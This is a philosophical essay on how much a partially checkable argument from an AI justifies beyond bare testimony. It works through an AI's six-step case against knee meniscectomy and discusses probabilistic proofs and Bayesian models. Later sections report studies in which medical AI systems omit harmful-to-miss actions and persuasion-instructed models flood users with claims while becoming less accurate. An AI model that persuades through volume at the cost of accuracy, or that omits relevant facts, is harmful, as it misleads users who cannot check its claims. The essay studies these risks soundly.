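# Partially checkable arguments from AI, and whether they justify more than bare testimony

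## Bare testimony, argument and the case in between

A partially checkable argument is one in which a given listener can verify some steps but not others. Specialists often give such arguments to outsiders, and AI systems now do the same when they give reasons for a conclusion and the user has the documents and training to check a few of them. Philosophers of testimony, who study how people learn from what others tell them, often start from simpler cases, in which a hearer either decides whether to believe a bare assertion or follows an argument from start to finish and no longer needs the speaker. Someone who checks part of an argument and then accepts its conclusion may be believing it for reasons, or may still be trusting whoever made the argument. It is also unclear how much better off they are than someone who had only the speaker's word.

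### Six steps against a knee operation

Take a patient of 52 whose knee has hurt for ten months. A surgeon has offered arthroscopic partial meniscectomy, a routine keyhole operation that trims a torn meniscus, the pad of cartilage that cushions the joint. The patient shows the scan report to an AI and asks whether to go ahead. The AI advises against it and gives its reasons in six steps:

1. According to the scan report, the patient has a degenerative tear (one from wear, not injury) and no established osteoarthritis.
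2. A Finnish trial called FIDELITY compared the operation with sham surgery. Five years later, 81% of the patients who had the real operation reported a better knee, against 88% of those who had the sham.
3. Out of every 100 patients, then, about seven fewer improve after the operation than after the sham, so this patient has little or no chance of gaining from it.
4. The researchers' analysis of the trial was sound.
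5. The trial's patients resembled this one in everything that matters to the result.
6. No better trial points the other way.

The patient can check the scan report, the published figures and the sum, but cannot check whether the analysis was sound, whether the patients in the trial were similar to them, or whether a better trial exists.

FIDELITY is a real trial. Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues (2013), in *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy versus Sham Surgery for a Degenerative Meniscal Tear*, randomly assigned 146 people to the operation or a sham, and after 12 months found no significant difference in two symptom scores or in pain after exercise. The AI's figures come from the five-year follow-up by Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues (2020), *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear*, which is free to read. A patient who looks them up will find that the table lists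 64 improved patients in a sham group of 74, which is 86%, not 88%. The note on missing answers explains the difference, since 64 of the 73 who answered is 88%. The subtraction is easy, but it gives only a net difference, which could hide some patients who gained from the trimming and more who lost by it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 19 points against the operation to 5 points in its favour, so even at the favourable end the operation would add only five improved patients in a hundred.

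For the analysis, Sihvonen and colleagues kept all patients in their randomly assigned groups, although eight had crossed over to the other treatment, and compared symptom scores with a mixed linear regression model. A patient can read all this in the paper and still not know whether those were the right choices.

Even surgeons disagree about how similar the trial's patients are to this one. The British Association for Surgery of the Knee, BASK (2026), accepts the trial as a legitimate contribution and agrees that surgeons should not offer the operation as a first treatment for degenerative tears. But it holds that some patients with no clear injury have a loose flap of meniscus that makes the knee catch or lock, and that the operation may help them if three to six months of physiotherapy have failed. The Finnish researchers excluded people with an obvious injury or a recently locked knee,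 but nearly half of their patients reported catching or locking at the start. They conclude that middle-aged and older people with such symptoms are particularly poor candidates for the operation. If this patient's knee catches now and then, the right advice may depend on which side is correct, and the patient can't tell which is.

A patient can at least search for a better trial, and will find a candidate. The Finnish paper's reference list includes a randomised study from 2014 in which Håkan Gauffin and colleagues concluded that knee arthroscopy benefits middle-aged patients. *Knee Arthroscopic Surgery in Middle-Aged Patients With Meniscal Symptoms* (Sonesson, Springer and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, describes the comparison. One group had an exercise programme, and the other had the same programme plus arthroscopy. Neither group had sham surgery. The FIDELITY researchers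 argue that without a sham, nobody can separate the effect of trimming the meniscus from the effect of having had surgery. That sounds right, but it is a judgement about trial design, and the patient has to rely on someone else's word for it.

On present evidence, the AI's advice is good for most such patients. HealthDay's *partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* (2026) gives the latest results. Osteoarthritis had progressed in 81% of the operated patients and 70% of the sham group, and 12% of the operated patients had gone on to a knee replacement or an operation to realign the shinbone, compared with 4% of the sham group. So the difficulty in this case is that the patient can judge little of the supporting evidence, not that the AI is misleading.

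### Believing on someone's word

If the AI had simply told the patient not to have the operation, that would have been bare testimony, the assertion of a conclusion without a supporting argument. An argument adds steps, each of which is a premise or an inference. A step is sound if the premise is true or the inference holds. It is natural to think bare testimony is inferior to argument, and that a careful person accepts it only when no argument is available.

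Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that accepting bare testimony is often more rational than thinking for oneself. He imagines a layperson, B, who has no evidence for a claim but has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig thinks B can then rationally believe the claim too, even if B has not done the relevant inquiry, could never do it, can't assess A's evidence and perhaps can't understand it. His main reason is that a person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs, since there is far too much relevant evidence for one person to examine in a lifetime. Experts also have to rely on other people's word. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of those authors would not know how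 a given number in the paper was produced. If it were irrational to believe something on another person's word, hardly anyone, including the paper's own authors, could rationally believe its result.

He concludes that patients should not diagnose themselves, even when doctors disagree and even after reading up on the problem. Laypeople may raise objections, but only experts can tell whether those objections are any good. Asking the right questions might expose a few quacks, but only the obvious ones. On this view, the knee patient's three checks would help a little with screening, but the patient should still defer to the doctor as much as before.

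Hardwig also holds, more strangely, that B's reasons are no evidence for A's claim and show only that A knows what he is talking about. One of his grounds is that the case for A's claim gets no stronger when B finds out about A's evidence. The total evidence stays the same, since nobody has run a new trial, but B seems to have gained grounds for the claim. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, counts an expert's belief as evidence for a hypothesis when the expert is more likely to hold it if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and by that standard B clearly has some evidence. This matters for the knee patient, because asking how much more an argument justifies than bare testimony only makes sense if bare testimony also gives some justification for the same claim. Hardwig thought most of his paper would stand even if B's reasons were evidence for A's claim, so long as they depend on A's reasons.

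B has good reasons to trust A. The basic dispute about testimony is whether a hearer needs such reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionists as those who require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, which must not ultimately come from testimony. Reductionists argue that without this requirement, a person could justifiably believe a random blogger. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless something counts against it. They object that the reductionist requirement is too strict, because under it small children could not learn from their parents and a traveller could not believe a stranger's directions to the hotel.

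Part of the case for this more trusting view seems weaker when the speaker is an AI. Thomas Reid, its eighteenth-century forerunner, appealed to a natural human disposition to tell the truth. Richard Foley, a recent defender, appeals partly to the similarity between other people and oneself, as Goldman points out. Neither reason applies to a machine without further argument. In a counterexample from Jennifer Lackey that is close to the AI case, someone sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, in which they seem to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to believe or doubt this, and critics of non-reductionism think that believing it would be irrational. A first-time user of an AI is perhaps more like the finder than the traveller. But most users have seen AI answers turn out right or wrong, and a reductionist can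 count that record as evidence.

Goldman does not try to settle the dispute, and it may not need settling for the knee patient, because what a hearer learns about a speaker can outweigh the default, whatever it is. In his example, someone sits in a parked car with eyes closed and listens to a person nearby describe the passing traffic. The listener has some justification for believing the descriptions, but loses it after opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded.

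### What an argument gives to someone who cannot follow all of it

Goldman himself considers a novice who must decide which of two supposed experts to trust, without the time or ability to become an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) object in *Non experts* that his novices are more competent and less biased than real ones. The terms he uses to discuss arguments can also be used to describe the knee case.

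He divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the expert's field, and the novice cannot establish from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to establish whether they are true, at once or later. Which kind a statement is depends on a person's position. The statement that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, but will be exoteric for anyone standing in the street there on the day. Similarly, a biostatistician with a bad knee could assess the FIDELITY analysis.

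A statement can also be esoteric because the novice doesn't understand it, or because the novice understands it but can't assess it. Most patients won't understand the sentence about a mixed linear regression model. They will understand "The trial's patients resembled you in everything that matters", but they still can't assess whether it is true. When an AI explains a statement in simpler terms, the patient can come to understand it without being able to assess it, and may overestimate how much the explanation has helped.

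Goldman then distinguishes two ways an argument can justify someone in believing its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the hearer becomes justified in believing the premises and in believing that they strongly support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion on that basis. The speaker has presented the argument, but the hearer's justification does not depend on the speaker's competence.

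In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer watches how someone argues, infers that this person has the greater expertise, and infers from this that the conclusion is probably true. Goldman's example is a debate in which one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never manages to answer back. The novice can't judge whether the answers are correct, but the pattern is some indication of who knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Such replies from an AI are almost no evidence of expertise, because it routinely replies that way.

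The knee patient's justification doesn't fit either kind exactly. Direct justification would require checking all six steps, and the patient has checked three. But the patient has done more than watch the AI perform. The AI has no opponent to outargue, and the patient has learned about the knee and the operation as well as about the AI. If the trial had found that 88% of patients improved after the real operation and 81% after the sham, the patient would have had some reason to go ahead, however expert the AI was. The checked steps bear on the conclusion itself, but only in combination with the unchecked ones. A seven-point difference among Finnish patients is no evidence about this patient unless the groups are alike in the right respects.

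Goldman uses R for an expert's own reasons and R* for a novice's reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. The patient has part of R and needs something like R* for the rest. The checks may also supply a little R*, since an AI that quotes a trial correctly has shown some care with sources, but that is not the same as skill at judging trials.

One clear gain over bare testimony is that the patient has to trust the AI only on three narrower claims, rather than on the whole question of whether to have the operation, and could take each claim to a surgeon or a statistician. But specialists argue about these same claims. BASK disputes which patients the figures apply to, not the figures themselves, which the patient looked up. So the patient's own checks mostly settled points that were already in little doubt.

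### How good the belief is, and what it rests on

Asking whether a patient believes for reasons or just trusts the AI combines two questions. The first is how well justified the belief is, meaning how likely the advice is to be right given everything the patient has to go on. The second is what the belief rests on, which philosophers call its basing. Some philosophers also hold that an authority's word should replace the hearer's own weighing of reasons, a view known as preemption. Grundmann, in *Experts*, likewise describes treating someone as an authority as deferring to them regardless of one's other reasons.

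What a belief rests on and how well justified it is are separate questions. Suppose two patients carry out the same three checks with the same care. One accepts the advice because of what the checks showed, while the other would have followed the AI anyway. They have the same evidence, but their beliefs rest on different things. A third patient checks nothing and takes the bare word of a surgeon with an excellent record on this kind of knee problem. That belief rests entirely on trust, but it may well be better justified than the belief of someone who has verified half of an argument from a source that is often wrong about medicine.

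## How far a listener can evaluate a step

The knee patient could check three of the AI's six steps, but that count is only a rough measure of how well the patient can evaluate the argument. "Checkable" can mean that the patient could do the check today, or that a statistician could do it for a fee. A patient who could look up a figure may never do so, and one who does may learn only that the AI copied it correctly, not that it is true.

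### Who can check a step, and what the check covers

Claims range from those nobody can check, to those only an expert can check, to those this listener can check with effort, to those this listener can check right now. The knee argument has examples of all four, sometimes within one step.

| Step | Who could check it | What the patient's own check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tear is degenerative, according to the scan report | The patient now, against the report; a radiologist, against the scan | The AI quoted the report correctly |
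| 2. 81% improved after surgery, 88% after the sham | The patient, after finding the paper | The AI quoted the paper correctly |
| 3. Seven fewer in 100 improve, so this patient has little or no chance of gaining | The patient now, for the sum; nobody, for what both treatments would do to this knee | The sum is right |
| 4. The analysis was sound | A biostatistician | Nothing |
| 5. The trial's patients resembled this one | Knee surgeons in part, though they disagree | Nothing |
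| 6. No better trial points the other way | The patient in part, by searching; a specialist more fully | A rival trial exists, which may or may not be better |

Step 3 contains the claim that nobody can check. A knee is either operated on or not, so nobody can observe both outcomes. Researchers can compare groups, but any conclusion they draw about one patient is an inference.

The expert and the patient differ mostly in how much time or money they would need to check a step. The patient could learn to assess the trial's regression model in a year or two, or pay someone who already can. An AI can make some steps much quicker to check. If it gives the page where the 81% and 88% appear, the patient can check step 2 in a minute. It can help much less with step 4, because the patient would also have to take much of its explanation of the model on trust.

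Being able to check a step is also different from having checked it. The patient could easily look up the 88% in the Finnish paper, but until they do, they have only the AI's word for it. If they look, they will find that the published table gives a slightly lower figure.

The last column of the table shows that the patient can check less than a count of three suggests. Looking up the figures confirms the quotation, but confirming that 81% of the operated patients reported a better knee would require the researchers' records, which the patient hasn't seen. Similarly, Step 1 is easy to verify because it begins "According to the scan report" and so only makes a claim about a document. But the argument needs the tear to *be* degenerative, so it also depends on the radiologist having read the scan correctly, a premise the AI never stated. An AI can make almost any step checkable by replacing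 a claim with somebody's report of it, which lets the listener verify more steps but leaves them no better off.

### What the argument leaves out

The hardest thing to check is whether the AI left out anything relevant, and the missing premise about the radiologist is a mild case of this. The patient can verify a quotation by finding the source and comparing the two. When something has been left out, the patient has no sentence to start from, and a patient who searches and finds nothing may have missed it.

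A listener can check every stated step of an argument and still miss an unstated fact that undermines its conclusion. This can't happen in a valid deductive proof, where true premises guarantee the conclusion whatever else is true, but most arguments outside mathematics don't give that guarantee. For example, "This drug helps most people with your condition" is a good reason to take the drug until someone mentions that you are allergic to it. The premise is still true, and it did give the conclusion some support.

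The AI could state outright that it has left nothing out, and it partly does so in steps 5 and 6. In step 5 it claims that there is no relevant difference between the patients, and in step 6 that there is no better trial. The patient can't settle either claim, because when an AI adds that nothing else matters, the listener has to check that too, and can only do so by looking outside the argument.

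Omission is a common failing in medical AI. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 100 real cases in which general doctors had asked specialists for advice. It compared the systems' recommendations with specialists' ratings of the benefit and harm of thousands of possible actions. Depending on the system, following the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a reader who verified every recommendation perfectly but looked no further would have caught less than a fifth of these errors. Prompts that encouraged completeness improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse.

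*IatroBench* (2026) reports the same pattern in six models. Their average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while none scored above 0.61 for harm from what it said. This evidence is somewhat weaker because Opus, one of the models tested, also did the scoring. Both benchmarks concern clinical advice, where a typical omission is a test or treatment the model should have recommended. Neither measures how often an AI leaves out evidence against its own conclusion, which is what the knee patient would most like to know.

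### What a passed check is worth

Even when a step is written out, a listener who checks it and finds no flaw may gain strong evidence that it is sound, or almost none. The strength of this evidence is measured by the check's likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a sound step passes divided by the chance that a flawed one does. By Bayes' rule, once the step passes, the listener multiplies the prior odds that it is sound by this ratio.

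Suppose a reader passes 95% of sound steps and 80% of flawed ones, as might happen when someone reads for plausibility and the flawed steps are well written. A sound step is therefore about 1.19 times as likely to pass as a flawed one (0.95/0.80). If a step was as likely to be sound as not before the check, a pass moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.19:1, which raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to about 54%.

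The same reader should take their rejection of a step much more seriously than their approval. They reject 5% of sound steps and 20% of flawed ones, so a rejection divides the odds that a step is sound by four, and a step at even odds drops to a 20% chance of being sound. But they reject only one in eight steps that start at even odds.

Looking up a number is a much better check. If the patient passes 99% of correct quotations and 2% of incorrect ones, the ratio is about 50, and a pass raises the probability that a quotation is correct from 50% to about 98%. (These percentages are made up, though experimenters have measured how well people tell right AI answers from wrong ones.) The ratio depends on the question as well as the reader. When the question is whether the trial's analysis was sound, the same lookup has a ratio close to one, because the figures from a badly analysed trial look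 just as plausible. At exactly one, a pass carries no information. The essayist Scott Alexander describes being in roughly this position with ancient history, where sound and crackpot arguments seemed equally convincing to him.

### Arguments that need no trust in their author

Some checks in mathematics have a likelihood ratio with a known minimum. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, checks whether a large odd number is prime by picking a smaller number at random and doing a quick calculation with it. A prime always passes, but a number that isn't prime fails for at least three quarters of the possible picks. Passing one round therefore gives a likelihood ratio of at least 4 in favor of the number being prime, and passing ten independent rounds gives a ratio of more than a million.

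Mathematicians still don't accept a series of passed rounds as a proof. The philosopher Don Fallis argued that they have no good epistemic reason for this, since they accept other proofs that are less certain. For example, the proof of the theorem classifying the finite simple groups takes up around 10,000 pages and almost certainly contains some invalid steps.

In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps. The expert doesn't need to know how the author came up with the steps or to trust the author about anything.

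A Miller–Rabin argument fails this standard even if the author publishes the 100 numbers picked and all the calculations, and the reader confirms that every calculation is right. When the number being tested isn't prime, up to a quarter of the possible picks may fail to show this, and a dishonest author could collect 100 of those. So the reader still depends on the author's testimony that the picks were random. Easwaran considers fixing a standard list of picks in advance, perhaps from the digits of pi. That doesn't always work either, because an author who needs only one prime from a large set could search for a composite number that happens to pass the test with those picks.

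The reader can rerun the test, but Easwaran argues that this would be a different proof because the reader's picks would be different. He adds that the author would have passed on a piece of evidence rather than an argument.

In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) rejects Easwaran's view that such arguments are not transferable. Easwaran counts proof sketches as transferable, but readers fill the gaps in a sketch in different ways. To check that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals. If both have received the author's proof, transfer can't require everyone to go through the same steps. Easwaran could require only that readers become convinced by considering the text, without running trials of their own, but Jackson thinks this just assumes that deduction is better. He regards the author's list of randomly picked numbers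 as part of the proof's history, like the remark "I first proved Lemma 4 in a different way", which no reader needs to verify. For Jackson, the mathematical content is that a certain number is prime and that anyone can become convinced of this by running the Miller–Rabin test on it.

Jackson seems right that the steps needn't be the same, and that a reader who reruns the test doesn't have to trust the author. But his definition is too broad. Scientists also tell sceptics to run the experiment themselves, and by that standard the Finnish knee trial is transferable to anyone who can recruit 146 patients and wait five years. Jackson does say that readers must be able to convince themselves "without undue effort", but then a primality test differs from a surgical trial only in how much effort it takes to repeat. Easwaran's term for what the two share, "reproducibility", is better, and he agrees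 that probabilistic proofs have it.

A published list of passed trials is only as reliable as the author's honesty in choosing them. A rerun doesn't depend on that honesty, but it provides no support until somebody does it. If an AI reports that a formula worked in 100 randomly chosen cases, the listener learns more by choosing and testing ten new cases than by going through the AI's list.

In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami defends the mathematicians on other grounds, arguing that anyone who thinks a probabilistic proof can give knowledge must also accept that people can know lottery propositions, such as that a particular ticket will lose, from the odds alone. Easwaran had already pointed out that the cases differ. The facts about the lottery are the same whether the ticket wins or loses, so their likelihood ratio is about one, while a primality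 test tends to give different results for primes and non-primes. Hamami's point is also about what counts as knowledge, and someone deciding whether to have an operation can act on a well-founded high probability without settling whether it counts as knowledge.

### When the listener is not a relevant expert

Easwaran defines transferability in terms of relevant experts. He grants that an outsider who asks a specialist about a result can't judge between methods, so the outsider's confidence rests entirely on the specialist's. A transferable proof may therefore give the knee patient no grounds for confidence beyond the specialist's word. The knee argument isn't transferable even to a biostatistician, who can't tell from the paper whether the researchers assigned patients at random.

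Transferability can still help an outsider indirectly, because it makes second opinions more independent. If an argument is transferable, a second expert who has worked through it and agrees has reasons that don't depend on the author's honesty. Otherwise, the second expert is partly relying on the author's word, and asking more experts may add little evidence. Easwaran makes a similar point in a comment under the blog post *Deductive proofs*. He accepts that mathematicians learn a great deal from testimony, but says the role of transferability is to ensure that no particular result essentially depends on it.

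### Steps that others could check

An outsider who has checked nothing might still have some reason to trust an argument because others could check it. Giving an argument in public gives experts more chances to catch a mistake than stating only the conclusion. The risk of being caught may make the speaker more careful. And if experts catch many of the bad arguments, one that nobody has refuted is more likely to be good.

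If experts can check an argument and the listener hears of no flaw, the argument is more likely to be sound. The increase can be large or negligible, depending on how often experts catch flaws and how often the listener hears about them. Suppose the listener would have a 90% chance of hearing about a flaw if there were one, and nobody wrongly reports flaws in sound arguments. Hearing nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1, or 10, and raises a 50% probability that the argument is sound to 91%. If the chance of hearing about a flaw is only 5%, the ratio is about 1.05 and the probability rises from 50% to only 51%.

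Being able to check a step matters most when the claim is startling. *Deductive proofs* describes how Edward Nelson announced a proof that PA, a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, is inconsistent. Mathematicians immediately began examining the proof. Terence Tao soon found a flaw, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who worked for publishers. An ordinary paper often has a single referee, who usually concentrates on key places and anything that looks suspicious rather than reading line by line, and takes the author's reputation into account. The editors thought that mathematicians would eventually find the mistakes in important papers. For the rest, one interviewee said only that peer review "adds a bit of certainty".

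Even important papers can go a long time without a proper check. In *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) describes a key lemma in one of his own papers that turned out to be false. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky found it himself in 1999 or 2000, while he was lecturing on the material and another mathematician, Pierre Deligne, was checking every step. A weaker lemma proved to be enough, but meanwhile the mistake could spread, since any proof that relies on a flawed one shares its error (Quanta Magazine, 2015). Voevodsky saw a general problem. He said that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, is "hardly ever checked in detail". An outsider, however, is likely to take the author's good name as a sign that the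 proof is safe.

His other example shows that finding an error may not be enough. In 1998 Carlos Simpson released a paper implying that the main result of a 1989 paper by Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov was false. Simpson couldn't say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear which side had made the mistake. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody challenged the two authors on it, and Voevodsky believed he was right until 2013. During those 15 years, an outsider could easily have mistaken the silence for approval.

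A report that someone has done the check is therefore much better evidence than the knowledge that someone could. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that many mathematicians want to hear from several experts who have checked a proof before relying on it because experts check in different ways, depending on what they know and prefer. Each additional expert therefore makes a serious error less likely. If ten readers like the one with a ratio of 1.19 pass a step and their mistakes are independent, a 50% chance that the step is correct rises to about 85%. If they all miss the same flaws, it rises only to 54%, as it would with one reader.

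The case for exposure is weakest when an AI gives an argument in a private chat. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models tried to change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults. Across persuasion strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. When instructed to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, and conversations in the study averaged nine minutes. Hardly anyone could have checked claims at that rate. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a large number of checkable claims was not evidence of accuracy.

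The amount AI writes may be part of the effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, against 54 for elite debaters. It lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. In both studies, the researchers had told the models to persuade. The knee patient has not, so an ordinary medical answer may well be more careful, but the patient can't tell that from the number of figures in it.

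Some steps of the knee argument have also been exposed to far more critics than others. Surgeons with a professional interest in the operation have been able to look for flaws in the Finnish trial since it was published in 2013. Even BASK accepts the trial as legitimate, which gives the patient some reason to believe steps 2 and 4 without being able to assess the statistics. Only the patient has seen the AI's claim that this particular knee resembles the ones in the trial, so the lack of objections to it is no evidence that it is right. The patient could change that by showing the argument to the surgeon who offered the operation, who has examined the knee and has a motive to find any mistake.

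## Does one unchecked step leave only trust?

The knee patient can check the scan report, the published figures and the sum, but has to accept the rest of the argument on the AI's word. A sceptic could say that this makes the checks pointless. The advice is well supported only if the AI is also right about the things the patient can't check, so the patient is trusting the AI anyway and might as well have asked for a one-line answer. The sceptic's reasoning has three premises:

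- P1: An argument supports its conclusion only if every step is sound.
- P2: The listener accepts at least one step on the AI's word.
- P3: A belief that needs testimony anywhere is no better justified than testimony.

P1 and P2 together imply that the patient's belief depends on testimony, and P3 implies that such a belief is no better justified than testimony. The sceptic concludes that the argument adds nothing to the AI's bare word.

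P2 is clearly true in the knee patient's case. P1 is false of many arguments, though nearly true of this one. P3 can be read in two ways, and it is false on the reading the sceptic needs.

### Arguments that can lose a step

Whether an argument can survive a bad step depends on how its premises support the conclusion. In a linked argument, the premises support the conclusion only when taken together. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (Hitchcock, 2014) gives this example: there is no life on Mars, because the planet's atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium, and it would not be if there were life there. Someone who accepts only one of these premises has no reason to conclude anything about life on Mars.

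In a convergent argument, each consideration supports the conclusion separately. Hitchcock's example is a case against capital punishment: it violates human rights codes, nobody can reverse it if the convicted person turns out to be innocent, and a long prison sentence deters crime just as well. A reader who can't assess the claim about deterrence can set it aside and still have two reasons to oppose the death penalty. P1 doesn't allow for this. ICAR's *Linked Argumentation* attributes to Douglas Walton the point that a critic can refute a linked argument by showing that one premise is false, but has to test each line of a convergent argument separately.

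Theorists disagree about whether separate reasons add up. John Pollock doubted it, holding that several independent arguments justify a conclusion only as well as the best of them does. Marcin Selinger thinks each new argument removes some of the doubt that the earlier ones left. On Selinger's scale, a claim at 1/2 is neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and a claim at 1 is fully acceptable. If two independent arguments would each raise a claim to 3/4 on their own, together they raise it to 7/8, because each closes half of the remaining gap. Hitchcock regards the disagreement as an unresolved clash of intuitions. It may matter less than it seems, because a listener gains from a second independent witness on either account. Pollock explained why two such witnesses are more convincing than one by treating their reports as premises of a single argument.

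It can also be hard to tell which structure an argument has. For example, someone might argue that a man has probably been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure* (Yu, 2025) notes that a reader can reasonably take these as two separate signs or as one joint reason. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) calls the general problem unsolved and objects that the usual tests require judging an argument's strength before working out its structure. In *Reply to Yu and Zenker* (2024), Freeman denies that his own version requires this.

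Even a linked argument can contain a false step without undermining its conclusion. Hitchcock adds the false premise "Mars is an asteroid" to the argument about Mars, and the conclusion still follows from the other premises. Small errors can be harmless too. If the AI had quoted 86% for the sham group in the Finnish trial instead of 88%, the operated patients, at 81%, would still have done no better. So P1 is too strict, and the sceptic should limit it to steps that the conclusion needs.

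With that correction, P1 fits the knee argument fairly well. The trial's figures are relevant to this patient only if the analysis was sound, the trial's patients were similar to this one, and no better trial contradicts it. If any of these conditions fails badly, the figures are no longer a reason to refuse the operation.

The American philosopher Charles Peirce thought that philosophers should avoid arguments built like this. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), he criticised Descartes for relying on a single thread of inference, which often depended on premises that were easy to overlook. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, so Peirce wanted reasoning to be more like "a cable whose fibers may be ever so slender", as long as they are numerous enough and closely connected. Haack adds in *From the Chain to the Cable* (2020) that Descartes had taken mathematical proof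 as his model.

A linked argument is usually weaker than its weakest step, so comparing it to a chain overstates its strength. If six independent steps each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is only a 53% chance that they all are. An AI could help the patient by adding reasons, but only if they are independent. The ten-year results of the Finnish trial are not an independent reason to refuse the operation, because they come from the same patients as the earlier results. A mistake in how the researchers assigned people to groups would undermine both.

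### Trusting someone on less

Suppose the patient could verify every step of the knee argument except the fourth, which is that the researchers' analysis was sound. The patient would still need the AI's word for that step. If there is a 90% chance that the AI is right about it, the whole argument has at most a 90% chance of being sound, however carefully the patient has checked the other steps. If P3 means that a belief can be no better supported than the testimony it needs, then P3 is true of any linked argument.

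But the sceptic needs P3 to mean that the belief is no better supported than it would be by the AI's word *for the conclusion*, and that doesn't follow. Someone who relies on the AI for the whole conclusion will go wrong if it has misread the scan report, misquoted the trial, got the sum wrong or misjudged the analysis. Someone who has ruled out the first three mistakes still has to trust the AI, but only to have judged the analysis correctly.

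If the sceptic's reading were right, even a proof that a computer had checked line by line would be no better than hearsay. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, imagines journals that require authors to submit every proof as a series of small formal steps. A technical assistant runs a program to check them and issues a certificate. Readers who believe a certified theorem have to trust the axioms, the rules of inference, the program, the computer and the assistant, who might have typed a false certificate. So their belief needs somebody's testimony. It would be absurd to conclude that they are no better off than if the assistant, who may know no mathematics, had simply told them that the theorem was true. They need the assistant only to report honestly what the program found. (Pelc doubts that short enough derivations exist for all theorems, but the comparison doesn't depend on this.)

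P3 also has the odd consequence that only the last check has any value. A patient who had verified five steps out of six would have gained nothing until they verified the sixth. It is more natural to think that each check removes one way for the argument to fail.

### The six steps in numbers

A simple model shows how much a listener gains from checking some of the steps. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be careful or careless, and the patient doesn't know which. Each step in its argument has a 0.98 chance of being sound if the AI is careful and a 0.80 chance if it is careless. For either kind of AI, the steps are sound or unsound independently of each other. The argument is linked, so the patient needs all six steps to be sound.

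These rates are invented, but they are not far from the rates at which people make mistakes in routine work. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) estimates from hospital studies that staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. It also cites a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, largely because of rounding and copying errors.

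If the patient checks nothing, the chance that all six steps are sound is 0.98⁶, or 0.886, for a careful AI and 0.80⁶, or 0.262, for a careless one. The patient doesn't know which AI this is, so the overall chance is the average of the two, 0.574. The chance would be the same if the AI had given only its conclusion. So the sceptic is right that an argument the listener doesn't check at all may be worth no more than bare testimony.

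Now suppose the patient checks three steps with a method that never makes mistakes and finds them sound. The first of two gains is that only three steps can still be wrong. The chance that the remaining three are all sound is 0.98³, or 0.941, for a careful AI and 0.80³, or 0.512, for a careless one. If the patient still thought the two kinds of AI equally likely, the chance that the whole argument is sound would be the average, 0.727.

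The three sound steps also give the patient evidence that the AI is careful. A careful AI is 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, times as likely as a careless one to produce a sound step. Three sound steps multiply the odds that the AI is careful by 1.225³, which raises them from 1:1 to about 1.84:1 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.648. The chance that the three unchecked steps are all sound is then 0.648 × 0.941 + 0.352 × 0.512, or 0.790. Dividing the chance that all six steps are sound (0.574) by the chance that the three checked ones are (0.727) gives the same answer.

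The next table shows how the figures change with the number of checks, if every check succeeds.

| Steps checked and found sound | Chance that the AI is careful | Chance that all six steps are sound, counting only the smaller remaining trust | The same chance, also counting what the patient has learned about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| 1 | 0.551 | 0.616 | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.666 | 0.717 |
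| 3 | 0.648 | 0.727 | 0.790 |
| 4 | 0.692 | 0.800 | 0.862 |
| 5 | 0.734 | 0.890 | 0.932 |

With one step unchecked, the patient still has to trust the AI, but there is a 93% chance that the argument is sound, compared with 57% for someone who has checked nothing.

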